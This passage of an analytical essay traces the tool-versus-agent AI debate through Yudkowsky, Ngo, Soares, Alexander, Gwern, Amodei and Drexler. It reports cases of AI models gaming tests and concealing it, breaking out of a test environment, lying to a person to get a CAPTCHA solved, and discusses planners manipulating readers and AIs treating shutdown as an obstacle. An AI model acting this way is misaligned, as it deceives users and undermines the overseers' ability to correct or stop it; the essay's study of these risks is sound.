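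Ngo then changed the design so that the planner receives a goal and a description of a hypothetical situation, and returns a plan that would work there. He thought this differed from an agent that tries to achieve something in its actual situation.

Yudkowsky accepted that a planner that cared only about imaginary problems was a coherent idea and would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". But he thought training a system on imaginary problems might not produce one, just as natural selection did not produce animals that care only about spreading their genes. He also thought a plan that would kill or corrupt its readers in the imaginary situation might do the same to its real readers. He then argued to Ngo that giving the planner a description of the real world would turn it, without any internal change, into the dangerous system Ngo had hoped to avoid. He concluded that the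 danger came from "the structure of planning" itself, not from caring about reality.

Soares anticipated readers' objection that the planner only describes plans, while the frightening system carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a real difference. But he said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" (a single typed instruction) from the frightening system, and was therefore likely to be dangerous in many of the same ways.

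The one-line remark restates Tallinn's 2011 point about a trivial "master" program. Yudkowsky added the inference that the two systems are similar because so little separates them. Little does separate them, as anyone who has built a scaffold around a language model knows. But that mainly shows how easily somebody could turn the planner into an agent, and Karnofsky had always accepted that a tool would be dangerous in the wrong hands. To show that the planner is dangerous even when nobody adds the line, Yudkowsky needs his other premise, that a strong search for plans will turn up plans that harm or manipulate their readers. Armstrong had earlier raised this worry about seductive plans, and nothing in the dialogue tests it.

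Ngo tried to weaken the premise by asking whether training could tilt a planner towards spending 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system that designs such machines and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. Ngo also proposed a planner that outputs only a short, general description. Yudkowsky wrote one, a command that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!", which is perfectly safe because no thought went into it. A short plan that worked would be hard to find, and he thought the danger lay in finding it.

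Ngo said he had in mind systems only somewhat beyond human ability, and Yudkowsky agreed that AIs already beat people at many tasks without a search general enough to threaten anyone. They did not settle how much more AIs could do without such a search. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* describes another reader's discussion of the dialogue with a friend called John. John thinks the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, and that people are wrong to locate it in an AI that decides and acts. On that view, an oracle that only prints plans still has the problem.

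Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the same subject in writing later that month, and Yudkowsky restated his position in two comments. He wrote that an AI that produces plans without carrying them out becomes an agent once somebody adds a switch that routes its output to a motor, so it can hardly think very differently from an agent. He said the same of AIs that answer questions, and asked which limited set of questions would be enough to save the world.

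### What Yudkowsky conceded about GPT-3

Yudkowsky saw GPT-3 as partly supporting his earlier views. In a 2008 debate, the economist Robin Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for many fields, with little carried over between them, while Yudkowsky had argued that AI would be more general. GPT-3 was simpler in design and more general than even Yudkowsky had argued, so he took it as evidence that the truth was further from Hanson's position than he had thought.

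He also told Ngo that AI abilities had grown a great deal without self-improvement, and that he might have missed this because he was arguing with Hanson instead of asking how he could be wrong in other directions. This matters for tool AI because in his 2012 reply he had called it unlikely, though not impossible, that people could build a smarter-than-human oracle that did not improve itself. GPT-3 showed that people could get much further than expected without a program that rewrites its own code, though it was not a smarter-than-human oracle.

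In a later conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether GPT-3 was evidence for the views of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects smoother progress than Yudkowsky does. Yudkowsky called it some evidence for "the Dario viewpoint", meaning that of Dario Amodei, who had also been on Karnofsky's call with Tallinn in 2011. He thought this viewpoint was close to Christiano's, and he counted GPT-3 in its favor because Amodei seemed to have made something like a prediction in advance. The evidence did not convince Yudkowsky that a GPT model with 300 trillion parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3, would match a human. But he said GPT-3 was real evidence that AI was advancing faster than he had expected, and that GPT-3's task needed shallower thought than he had expected.

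These are real concessions, but they concern the speed and route of AI progress, not whether a powerful tool would be safe. Yudkowsky's record is also hard to judge, because when Ngo asked him what abilities he had predicted between 2008 and 2015 for the years before AGI, he could not think of any in particular.

Yudkowsky was fairly sure that GPT-4 would not start producing correct scientific papers, and largely expected the same of a GPT-5 that was simply a larger GPT-3. It would also surprise him if people found some other way to do science with shallow systems within five years, though he could imagine an AI that made up for its shallowness by thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute in place of one deep thought an hour. If such a system succeeded, his first reply would be that it must have learned enough shallow things to add up to something deep. This makes his view difficult to refute,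 because an AI that failed at science would support his description of language models as shallow, while one that succeeded might no longer count as shallow.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Ngo pointed out in his write-up of 25 September that AI had mastered chess, Go and protein folding with systems far less general than people had thought necessary. He expected this trend to continue, with AIs becoming superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research before they became agents able to take over the world. He admitted that hindsight weakened his case, since he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared.

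Ngo thought Yudkowsky would disagree about mathematics, but Yudkowsky said he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, before the world ends. He did not expect that before then an AI would design molecular machines that proteins could build. He called these different orders of problem and thought only the second offered a path to a pivotal act.

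In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis was proved using AI. This fits Ngo's forecast well, but it is weak evidence against Yudkowsky, who had said five years earlier that such a proof would not trouble him. It doesn't count as a success for him either, because he had allowed for such a proof but had not predicted it.

How AI became good at mathematics is more informative. Yudkowsky had imagined a shallow, specialist system that learns proofs by playing against itself and never abstracts mathematics as deeply as people do. The leading models of 2026 are general and can do mathematics, write programs and handle office work, so the skills did arrive together, as his comparison with red and blue cars suggests. But his conclusion also depends on AI going from such skills to taking over the world, and Ngo had expected a wide gap between the two. The gap has been wide enough for AI to solve one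 of the hardest problems in mathematics without crossing it, though the proof cannot show how much wider it is.

### Why Scott Alexander changed his mind

The dialogue persuaded at least one prominent reader, the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander, who reviewed it in January 2022. Eric Drexler, an engineer who pictures advanced AI as many task-focused services, had earlier convinced Alexander with an argument for tool AI. Alexander wrote that Yudkowsky's counterargument had "unconvinced" him.

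Alexander defined tool AI as an AI that does one specific thing very well, like a chess program that cannot drive a car, whereas Karnofsky meant a general AI that displays its answers. Much of the review is therefore about whether narrow programs can keep getting stronger without becoming general agents. Alexander thought history so far supported the view that they can. As late as 1979, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had speculated that a program able to beat the best chess players might prefer to study something else.

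To show how a tool could contain an agent, Alexander imagined GPT-∞, a version of GPT-3 that predicts text perfectly. If someone gave it the opening of a paper that completely solved the problem of making AI safe, it would write the rest, and the solution would be correct because its predictions are perfect. If someone described the present world and asked what actions a malevolent, superintelligent agent took there, it would get every action right for the same reason. GPT-∞ must therefore contain a complete model of such an agent, and would become one if somebody connected that model to an output device. Alexander thought this was what Yudkowsky meant by one line of shell command.

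The example was a new argument and, unlike the 2012 objections, is about a text predictor. It depends on assumptions that Alexander called silly, one of which is that a "perfect" prediction must be true. A program that predicts text perfectly would continue an opening with whatever most likely follows it in the kind of text it learned from. No such text contains a working solution to AI safety or a record of what a superintelligence did, so the most likely continuation would be a mistaken paper on AI safety or a science-fiction story about a superintelligence. The example works only if the program goes beyond anything people have written and is right. An imperfect model of a superintelligent agent may also be far less capable than the agent, so connecting the model to the world might not produce anything superintelligent.

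The last assumption is that somebody makes the connection. Alexander conceded that this made GPT-∞ less worrying than many other cases, because GPT-∞ is not trying to add the missing line itself. He suggested that training might add the line by accident if a malevolent agent earned more reward than a well-behaved tool. That fear is reasonable for reinforcement learning, but it applies less well to pretraining, where training favors scheming only if it improves the model's predictions.

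Alexander was convinced that oracles *can* become agents by accident, but he could not say whether the chance was 50% or 99%. He asked Yudkowsky, who replied with a rule of thumb that a plan even a careful pessimist rates 99% likely to work has perhaps a 50% chance in reality, and one that an optimist rates at 60% has less than 1%. The reply shows how pessimistic Yudkowsky was, but it does not estimate the chance that an oracle becomes an agent.

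### Solving long tasks and wanting things

By 2023 many people had used chatbots that seemed to want very little, and some asked when those who had predicted agent-like AI would admit their mistake. In November of that year, Soares replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. The AIs of the time were poor at long tasks, such as a new large-scale engineering project or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing, and Soares claimed that this was more or less the same fact as their showing little sign of wanting anything.

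Soares defined wanting by behaviour. An AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever it feels, if anything. A chess program wants checkmate in this limited sense, because it gets there however its opponent moves. Long projects in the real world keep running into surprises, so a system can finish them only if it keeps returning to its target instead of drifting towards a new one each time. Soares thought this was so close to a tautology that it was odd to treat wanting and the ability to finish long projects as distinct.

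He also claimed, with what he said was even less argument, that the targets an AI pursues may not be the ones its makers trained it on or asked for. Humans evolved to want good food and admiring friends, which once led them to have many descendants, but they later invented birth control. An AI that is good at getting around obstacles may likewise pursue something unintended, and will then treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle.

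Soares reached an old conclusion by a partly new argument. He explains why language models did not look like agents, while still expecting that later ones would. His argument also implies a pattern that people can check as AIs take on longer tasks.

Commenters attacked the link between the two halves of Soares's argument. One described a language model that receives a goal and a list of the obstacles met so far, and suggests what to do next. If its suggestions are good, somebody who follows them will achieve the goal over a long period. The model and user together want the goal in Soares's sense, but the model has only answered questions, which makes it almost exactly Karnofsky's tool. Soares could reply that a model good enough at giving such advice would acquire targets of its own, but that reply relies on his second claim, which he argued least. The near-tautology is only about systems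 that finish long tasks, and does not show that their targets belong to the AI or differ from what the user asked for.

Another reader, who reviewed the post for the forum's selection of the best writing of 2023, voted strongly against it. He accepted the link but listed three ways it might not lead to disaster. An AI might also want to behave with integrity, and want that more than its other goals. Its makers might design its wants so that betrayal never appeals to it. Or people might choose not to build AIs that pursue long tasks on their own, for instance by using oracles and keeping humans in the loop. Soares had not discussed any of these. The third amounts to choosing tool AI as a policy despite the pressure to do otherwise.

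### "Aren't AIs just tools?"

Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer the tool question briefly in its online supplement, under the heading *Aren't AIs just tools?*. Their reply differs a good deal from the one Yudkowsky gave Karnofsky.

They begin by describing AIs as "grown, not crafted". Engineers train a model and get whatever behaviour the training rewards, so they cannot get a docile tool just because they want one. The supplement gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. Anthropic reported that the model occasionally returned the values a test expected without solving the general problem, or changed the test. Some users said it hid the cheating by spreading the code across different files.

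This argument is new. In 2012, both sides assumed that programmers would decide what each part of the program did. The Claude example also bears on the safety claim. The model was working as an agent in a coding environment, but code that only appears to work would mislead a user just as badly if the model merely displayed it. The errors also consistently lean towards whatever passes the test. Another of their examples, models that make up answers when told to say "I don't know", is weaker. Karnofsky always expected a tool to make mistakes, and the authors themselves attribute the invented answers to their closer resemblance to the text the models learned from.

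They also say that language models already take initiative. Their book describes how o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and how an earlier OpenAI model got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. When the person asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. These cases show that a language model can find an unexpected route to a goal, including by deceiving someone. But both models were working as agents, with a task and some means of acting on it, so the cases do not show what a model of the same ability would do if it could only answer questions.

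Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that companies are making agents on purpose, because users want them and investors are excited about them. This restates the pressure claim with evidence that nobody had in 2012. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft, Google and xAI were promoting agents too. Muehlhauser had worried that one reckless team would build an agent after six careful ones, but these companies were among the largest developers in the field.

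## Does Gwern think his prediction about tools becoming agents came true?

Gwern thinks his prediction came true. He wrote in 2021 that his case against tool AI basically still stood, and in 2023 that language models were becoming agents "exactly as predicted". He was right that companies would want to build agents, but less accurate about how they would do it. In his 2016 essay, he gave reinforcement learning the main role, whereas the first AIs with broad abilities learned by predicting text. In 2024 he said this had surprised him, though he did not present it as a correction to the essay.

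In the essay, Gwern argued that agents would win customers because a tool has to wait for a person. He also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, even at answering questions. Either claim could be true without the other, and the record since 2020 supports the first better than the second.

### The cost of waiting for a person

Suppose a person has to approve everything an AI proposes. The AI gets faster every year and the person does not. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much this matters. If a share p of the total time goes to the part that improves, and that part becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

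1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Take a trading program and a human checker who each account for half the time. If engineers make the program 100 times faster, the whole process speeds up by 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), which is 1.98 times. Even an infinitely fast program would only double the speed.

Firms also become more tempted to remove the checker as the program gets faster. At the start, removing the checker would make trading twice as fast. Once the program is 100 times faster, the checker accounts for 99% of the time a trade takes, and removing the checker would make trading 101 times faster. Gwern concluded that a firm might then replace the person with an AI that was worse in many other respects.

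Gwern thought that people checking a machine's work would eventually add errors as well as delay. His example was advanced chess, in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used a program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the programs did most of the playing, and even people who were not grandmasters added a lot by choosing among the suggested moves. From around 2007, by his account, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, decided more and more games. People now mostly prepare openings. He expected the same elsewhere, because people who rely on a machine lose the skill they need to check it.

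Amdahl's law is sound, but how much it matters depends on the job. It assumes that the machine is idle while a person checks its work, but the person can approve a whole plan, check a sample of the results, or review one batch while the machine works on the next. Some jobs are also slow for other reasons. One of Gwern's examples of a tool is an AI that picks out promising drug molecules for doctors to test. Trials take years, so a firm would gain almost nothing by skipping the hour someone spends reading the list. High-frequency trading, where microseconds matter, is close to the worst case for human approval.

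Gwern concluded more broadly that people would systematically prefer agents unless the agents were considerably worse. He thought people had only ever wanted tools as a substitute for agents. A driver, for example, wants to arrive without driving, rather than to get good advice about the route. He allowed that regulation, fear of rare disasters, or worries about somebody hacking a whole fleet of machines might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expected the pressure to adopt them to remain.

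### Why agents might also think better

Gwern considered his argument about intelligence the more important of the two. Even an AI that only answers questions can choose which parts of a question to concentrate on, whether to work longer on a hard problem, and when to look something up. During training, it could choose which examples to learn from, and it could even help design its successor. Gwern counted all these as actions and argued that a system that learns to choose them well will beat one that processes whatever people give it.

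A program that chooses its own examples can learn from far less data. For example, a program might have to find the setting, between 0 and 1, at which a machine starts to fail. It needs roughly 1/ε trials at random settings to locate that point to within ε. If it can choose the settings, it can try the midpoint, rule out half the range, and repeat, which takes about log₂(1/ε) trials. For an accuracy of one thousandth, that is about 10 trials instead of 1,000. Gwern cited a result of this form from Burr Settles's 2010 survey of active learning.

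Other examples in the essay involve situations that a fixed dataset doesn't cover. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in recorded human games, which by Gwern's account made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that did not appear in those games. A program trained only on human games can also fail badly against a strategy so poor that no human in the records tried it. The problem is worse for a robot arm, because a dataset of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips to learn from.

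Bostrom remarked that only very capable software comes up with dangerous "creative" plans. Gwern argued the converse, that nobody can build a tool that capable without letting it search for such plans.

He also offered what he called a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except talk, and it is then a tool. So if A is the set of all possible agents, T the set of all possible tools, and V(x) measures how well a system x performs, then T lies inside A and

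max V(x) over A ≥ max V(x) over T.

The best agent therefore does at least as well as the best tool, and does better wherever acting helps.

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best systems that could exist. Developers get whatever system their training finds with the money and data they have, and a larger set of possible systems can be harder to search. An agent that could learn to keep quiet may not learn it within the budget. The same reasoning would also prove that the best agent is at least as safe as the best tool, since the agent could choose only to talk, but nobody in the debate would treat that as a reason to build agents.

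Gwern conceded part of this. He added the conditions that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting is useless and must plan far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. He also admitted that systems with more choices are harder to build, sometimes need more data, and can need much more computing power to train. But he expected agents to end up ahead in the long run, probably by a growing margin as computers and datasets grew.

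GPT-3 showed that the best possible system can differ from the one developers can afford to build. With the methods and budgets of 2020, training on a fixed collection of text produced a far more general system than any agent trained by trial and reward. After GPT-3, one LessWrong commenter concluded that very capable tools looked possible and easier to build than agents, and complained that Gwern's essay addressed neither point. This is a little unfair, because Gwern had listed ways in which agents are harder to train. But he had not suggested that these difficulties might let a tool become general first.

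### A wide definition of agency

The definition of an agent matters to Gwern's verdict because his essay uses the word in several ways. In Karnofsky's 2012 scheme, a tool displays its result and an agent acts on it. Gwern sometimes used the same distinction, as when he wrote about trading programs and drones. At other times he called a system an agent because reinforcement learning had shaped it, or because it made choices inside its own calculations.

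YouTube replaced its recommendation system, which predicted the video a viewer would watch next, with one trained by reinforcement learning. Gwern quoted the work's lead author, who said the new system could "lead the users toward a different state" instead of recommending familiar videos, and who called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. Gwern presented this as an agent replacing a tool, but under Karnofsky's definition both systems are tools, because they display a list of videos and the viewer still decides what to watch.

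This weakens Gwern's claim that a tool lost to an agent, since nobody removed the human from the loop. It weakens Karnofsky's safety claim more, because training rewarded the system for the effect its recommendations had on people. Training therefore favored steering users, even though the program only makes suggestions.

Gwern treated Karnofsky's favourite example in the same way. He pointed out that drivers follow the routes Google Maps suggests and so change the traffic it measures. He also assumed that Google constantly experiments on its users to increase use of the software. He wrote that this produced a "secret agent" with a hidden goal, whatever its designers had intended. He offered no inside evidence about how Google trains the software. If customer feedback is enough to make a product an agent, nearly every successful online service is one, and tools turn into agents by definition.

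### GPT-3 imitating agents

Gwern later added to the essay that Bostrom's warning about the planner a powerful tool may contain had struck him as "mostly theoretical" until he saw how well GPT-3 could play the part of an agent after learning only to predict text. He said that learning to imitate is itself a form of reinforcement learning that uses recorded behaviour instead of fresh trials. As an explicit case he named Decision Transformer, a program that learns from recordings of past attempts at a task. Given a target score, it predicts the actions that would lead to that score.

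The remark is a real change of mind towards greater worry. GPT-3 showed that a program can learn to imitate goal-directed behaviour even if nobody trained it to pursue a goal. But Bostrom's planner acquires more computing power because that would help it find an answer. When GPT-3 wrote a scheming character's lines, the scheme was part of the text, and GPT-3 was not using it to predict the next word better. Gwern's observation therefore makes part of Bostrom's scenario more plausible but doesn't show that the rest of it happens.

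In another note, Gwern cited experience with GPT-3 and GPT-4 to support his doubts about human checking. He wrote that OpenAI had struggled to get good enough human ratings of its models' answers because raters easily fell for text that was fluent but wrong, or that covered subjects they knew nothing about. This is good evidence against relying on a person to approve what a tool displays, but it applies just as much to people who supervise agents.

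### "My rebuttal still basically stands"

In November 2021, a LessWrong reader asked how Karnofsky's 2012 objections looked after almost ten years. Gwern replied that his rebuttal basically still stood, citing military drones as evidence. He had predicted that promises to keep a human in charge of every drone strike would collapse within years. He now wrote that fully autonomous drones might already be killing people in Libya. He also said the US Department of Defense had stopped promising that humans would always authorise such actions and merely wanted its AI to be "equitable" or "traceable".

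The drone prediction is one of Gwern's most specific, and its direction was right, but it is narrower than the claim he used it to support. Armed forces face unusually strong pressure to act quickly, since an enemy may destroy a drone that waits for instructions. A drone that picks its own targets is also a narrow system. Such drones support the economic argument that people will give up approval for speed, but they aren't evidence about whether agents are more intelligent than tools. The evidence about Libya was also uncertain, as Gwern's wording made clear.

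He then said that if he were writing the essay again, he would put more emphasis on how "slippery and unprincipled" GPT-3 and similar models had shown the line between tools and agents to be. He compared agency to security holes in badly written software, which appear by default and are hard to keep out. In his view, designers of a capable AI could no longer assume that it lacked agency merely because they had not tried to add any.

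This claim does not fit easily with the one he made in 2016. That essay treated tools and agents as competitors, and argued that agents would win because they performed better. By 2021 Gwern thought that a capable tool was already partly an agent. If so, competition between them matters less, and it is harder to say that agents have beaten tools. The new claim is also worse for Karnofsky, because a company or government that resisted the pressure to build agents might get one anyway.

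### The argument with shminux

The clearest challenge to Gwern came in 2023 from shminux, a LessWrong commenter who had followed the debate from the start. He wrote that the argument about tools becoming agents had almost convinced him, but that language models showed "a very surprising lack of agency". As far as he could tell, no alignment theorist had predicted that an AI could seem so intelligent while acting so little like an agent. He said he would trust their warnings more if their theories made good predictions.

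He was commenting on *AGI isn't just a technology*, a post that endorsed Gwern's essay and added another reason to expect agents. It argued that people solve hard problems by setting sub-goals, which lets them divide up a problem or work backwards from the result they want. AI developers will probably want their systems to do the same, and an AI that chooses its own sub-goals is already well on the way to being an agent.

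Gwern disagreed with shminux, answering that language models show "an enormous amount of agency". He said they write plans without being asked and can usefully control robots without further training. He attributed this to their training data, all of which comes from people, who are agents. As he recalled, somebody took only a few weeks in June 2020 to connect OpenAI's model to a command line and try to make it run by itself. He also noted that Google's LaMDA and other models soon gained access to the live internet, that a startup called Adept set out to turn language models into agents, and that OpenAI added plugins that let its models browse the web and run code.

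shminux replied that perhaps they understood agency differently. A language model will use the tools people give it, but he saw no drive in it to change the world to its liking. Models "react to stimuli, then go silent again". He didn't rule out that such a drive would appear one day, only said that it was lagging conspicuously behind the models' other abilities.

Gwern and shminux were each partly right. Gwern's list is good evidence that there is pressure to turn tools into agents, because people began turning a text predictor into an agent almost as soon as they could use one. Companies have since gone much further. But shminux was asking what the models did when people left them alone, and most of the list describes what people did to the models. Gwern's point about training data doesn't answer this question, because a model trained on many plans will write plans, but it can continue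 the text of a plan without trying to carry it out.

Gwern wrote "exactly as predicted" about competition making AIs more agentic, and he had a strong case on that point. shminux complained that nobody had predicted the order of events, in which an AI could write essays and computer code years before it could reliably finish a long task alone. Gwern did not point to any earlier prediction of that order, and he wrote in his 2016 essay that agency is what makes an AI intelligent, which suggests the opposite.

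*AGI isn't just a technology* gives shminux a more modest answer. It agrees that language models were "marvelously non-agentic and intelligent" and expects this to change. The argument for agents, it says, allows AI to improve in other ways first, but predicts that people will then add agency to those improvements. It leaves open how large the advantage of agency will be in the near term, and allows that the advantage might be so small that hardly anyone uses it. That is a fairer reading of the argument than "exactly as predicted", but it also shows that the argument doesn't predict much about timing.

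Another reader had already sided with Gwern that April. Commenting on *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, the reader credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI but thought Gwern's prediction was ultimately proving more accurate.

### Did Amodei's view of 2013 age badly?

Another 2023 discussion was about whether Yudkowsky had been wrong about neural networks, the type of program that language models are. Gwern admitted that he, Yudkowsky and nearly everyone else on LessWrong who had looked at neural networks had been wrong about how soon they would succeed. In 2008 the networks had seemed "a colossally long way away". Gwern still agreed with Yudkowsky's main objection, that nobody could understand such networks well enough to trust them with great power.

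Gwern also reviewed other people's records, including Dario Amodei's. He praised Amodei for seeing how much adding computing power would achieve. But according to Gwern, Amodei seemed to think in 2013 that neural networks would tend not to have goals, and that people could easily confine them to answering questions, which they would do by looking things up in databases and reasoning by transparent logic. Gwern said that this "tool AI" view "has not aged well" and made Amodei's company, Anthropic, "ironic indeed".

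The likely source is a meeting on 27 October 2013 between Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, then a computer science graduate student at Stanford. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014) published a summary that all five approved. According to the summary, Amodei and Steinhardt thought an "oracle-like" system for answering questions was relatively plausible, and that its inner workings would not be too hard for people to examine. Yudkowsky thought such a system would be really hard to build.

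MIRI's edited transcript shows that Gwern's summary is only partly fair to Amodei. Steinhardt described the database. He imagined a system that turns an English question into a logical formula and looks up the answer, and suggested that Amodei thought people could build one. Amodei's own description was looser. He said a system might have "a very agent-like, goal-like process" inside while, at the top level, it did little more than print an answer on a screen. He found it hard to imagine a system that did not somewhere consider alternatives and score them. Earlier in the meeting, he had said that people cannot tell exactly what happens inside a system that recognises images.

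Amodei was more confident about oracles. Yudkowsky imagined asking an AI to design a facility that makes proteins to cure malaria. The design might also contain the seed of a small AI, described in the AI's explanation as something like a "malaria efficiency enhancer". Amodei was surprised by the idea that nobody would catch this, since the system could print out its forecasts, which would differ depending on whether the small AI was there. This confidence in printouts is the part of his view that has held up worst, because a language model's forecasts, like its explanations, need not match whatever produced the design.

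Yudkowsky's own estimate at the meeting has problems too. He told Amodei that people could perhaps build an oracle with no goals, but that it would take 50 years longer than building a Friendly AI. GPT-3 arrived seven years after the meeting, before anyone had built a Friendly AI. It was far weaker than the complete mind Yudkowsky meant, but it answered questions on almost any subject.

A reader in the 2023 discussion made roughly this defence of Amodei, asking whether language models hadn't turned out more human-like and more like oracles than people had expected. Gwern agreed about "human-like" but said this was why they were not "even remotely oracle like". He said nothing in a language model resembles looking up facts in a database and reasoning about them transparently. He added that even the steps a model writes out before an answer can mislead. A model may still answer correctly when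 researchers put mistakes into the worked examples it reads, so it cannot simply be following the steps.

The reader explained that they were using "oracle" in Bostrom's sense, to mean an AI that answers questions and does not act. In that sense the reader was right about the language models of the time, and had also suggested that this might change once developers used reinforcement learning to add planning. Gwern's reply was strong evidence against the transparency claim, but it did not address the point about acting. Amodei was therefore too hopeful about seeing inside an oracle, but closer to the truth than Yudkowsky about whether people could build one.

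### "The cherry on the cake"

Gwern described his clearest change of mind about how AI would develop in his *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, recorded in August 2024. He told Patel, a podcaster, that he thought people had expected too much after AlphaGo's success. Large reinforcement learning projects then "fizzled out" because they could not solve hard problems outside simulated games. When the GPT models appeared, he saw that reinforcement learning would be "the cherry on the cake", a small amount of training that makes an already capable model do something specific. Before that, he said, it had seemed that developers would have to build the whole system by brute force from rewards.

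This substantially revises the view in the 2016 essay, where Gwern wrote that every sufficiently hard problem becomes a reinforcement learning problem. The essay's current version also calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", which fits the later view better. In the cake picture, a model gets most of its intelligence from studying a fixed collection of text, much as the essay's tools do, and is then trained to be an agent. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, has proposed a similar division in response to the essay.

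In the same interview, Gwern qualified the economic argument, perhaps without meaning to. Patel asked whether companies would automate their chief executives or their workers first. Gwern expected them to start with the workers and move up, until a few human executives oversaw a firm of AIs. If people kept any advantage, he thought it would lie in long-term vision and taste. A leader like Steve Jobs would accept or reject every proposal from the AIs below. On that view, firms led by humans should beat firms made up entirely of AIs, whose choices would be easy to justify but short-sighted.

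Gwern had said that competition would remove bottlenecks such as a person who reads proposals and turns most of them down. Here the person is an advantage, because their judgement is worth more than the time it takes. The two positions are compatible if the advantage is temporary, as it was in advanced chess, where people who picked among the programs' moves were useful for some years and then became a liability. Gwern joked that he would still be choosing between essays by his "AI minions" when the nanobots began to eat him, so he seems to expect something similar.

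By January 2025, Gwern was describing a development much closer to his original argument about intelligence. On 16 January, Willison (2025), a programmer's blog, quoted his suggestion that much of the point of a model like OpenAI's o1 was to produce training data for the next one. Whenever o1 reaches a correct answer, its developers can cut out the dead ends and train a successor on the clean version. He compared this with AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which had improved by learning from their own games. The tools in his essay could not do this, because they only gave their best guess from a fixed collection of data.

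In the discussion that followed, he explained that the method needs a good model to begin with because most attempts at a hard problem fail. If 1,000 attempts produce one useful solution, developers can use it for training, but if they produce none, the model doesn't improve. The essay's robot arm had the same problem when it moved at random. Text prediction solved it for language models by making them good enough to succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning could then improve them further. So the argument about intelligence began to hold for general AI only after a system that looked like a tool had provided the starting point. Gwern also cautioned that until such training helped with very different kinds of problem, it might be a one-time trick for raising test scores.

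Gwern does not seem to have directly judged tool AI since 2023. His later remarks are about how companies train and use their models, and he did not say what they imply for the essay.

### What would have proved him wrong?

Gwern set no date for agents to overtake tools, and he named circumstances in which they might not. If customers had kept using tools, he could have answered that agents were still considerably worse, or that laws and fear of disaster were holding them back. Both answers would have been reasonable in 2021, when the best-known language models only returned text. A prediction that the pressure "will always be there" cannot be proved wrong unless someone specifies how strong the pressure is.

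The economic argument could still have been proved wrong. If agents were as good and as cheap as tools, the law allowed them, and most customers still insisted on approving each step, Gwern would have been mistaken. Instead, developers found plenty of demand when they began to offer agents in earnest. This supports the argument, but it does not show that human approval will disappear from slow or dangerous work.

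Gwern's argument about intelligence can be tested only if agency is defined narrowly, as training by reinforcement. On that definition, the essay implies that the most capable systems should come from reinforcement training. The evidence from 2020 until about 2024 was mostly against this, but models such as o1 then provided some support for it. If agency also includes every choice a program makes inside its own calculations, no evidence could count against the argument. Gwern counts "attention", a method by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input than others, as such a choice. GPT-3 used attention throughout, so even the system that most resembled Karnofsky's tool would count as a success for agents.

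## Does Drexler think language models fit his AI services model?

Drexler thinks language models largely fit his AI services model. In 2023 he reviewed his January 2019 report and concluded that its abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models were far from anything he had anticipated. He also conceded that they weakened one of his arguments against general agents, and that such agents might be easier to build than he had thought. His verdict is most convincing on how companies develop and sell AI, and least convincing on the internal structure of AI systems, where he had made his most specific claims.

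### General intelligence without a general agent

Drexler became known for his work on nanotechnology and later wrote about AI at the Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking about advanced AI in terms of services and objected to the habit of picturing it as one powerful mind with its own goals. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, typically with limited time and resources. Translating a book and steering a car are both services. Large services use smaller ones, as a self-driving car uses a vision system.

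In Drexler's model, generality comes from the service of developing new services, so no single system has to be generally intelligent. If AI systems can find out what a customer wants, then design, test and upgrade a system that provides it, the whole collection can take on any task, even if each part has a narrow job. Drexler named the model "comprehensive AI services". In a talk with the same title as the report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" has the same role in the name as "general" has in AGI.

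Drexler expected this because, if AI can gradually automate every human task, it can also automate AI research, which consists of human tasks. Progress would then speed up, perhaps very sharply, as developers' methods and tools improved, without any program needing to rewrite itself. This is a fuller answer than Karnofsky gave in 2012 to the objection that AGI would come from a self-rewriting program.

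Drexler's clearest example of a superintelligent system that isn't an agent was a translator. Knowing more about history, chemistry and human motives makes a translator better, but even one that knew everything about the world would only turn one string of text into another. Alexander gave a simpler version in his 2019 *Book Review*, imagining a future Google Translate that handles complicated multilingual puns but is still just a translation app. Yudkowsky later talked him out of this view.

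### How the model differs from tool AI

Karnofsky and Drexler both reasoned from ordinary software, and both denied that great ability requires an AI with goals of its own. But many of Drexler's services act, which a tool in Karnofsky's sense never does. Drexler called self-driving cars agents and thought people would want many more systems that plan and act. In his model, an agent is acceptable if its task has limits. If developers judge a system by quality and cost on one task, any effort it spends on other aims lowers its score, so he expected strong optimisation to keep it on the task.

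The two men also relied on different kinds of transparency. Karnofsky wanted the user to see the reasons for an answer. Drexler accepted that the inner workings of neural networks might stay opaque, but thought developers could still control what information each component receives, how much computing power it has and what it remembers. They could also have some components propose plans and others look for flaws. Drexler's version requires less than Karnofsky's and suits language models better, because developers can limit what a model receives without understanding how it works.

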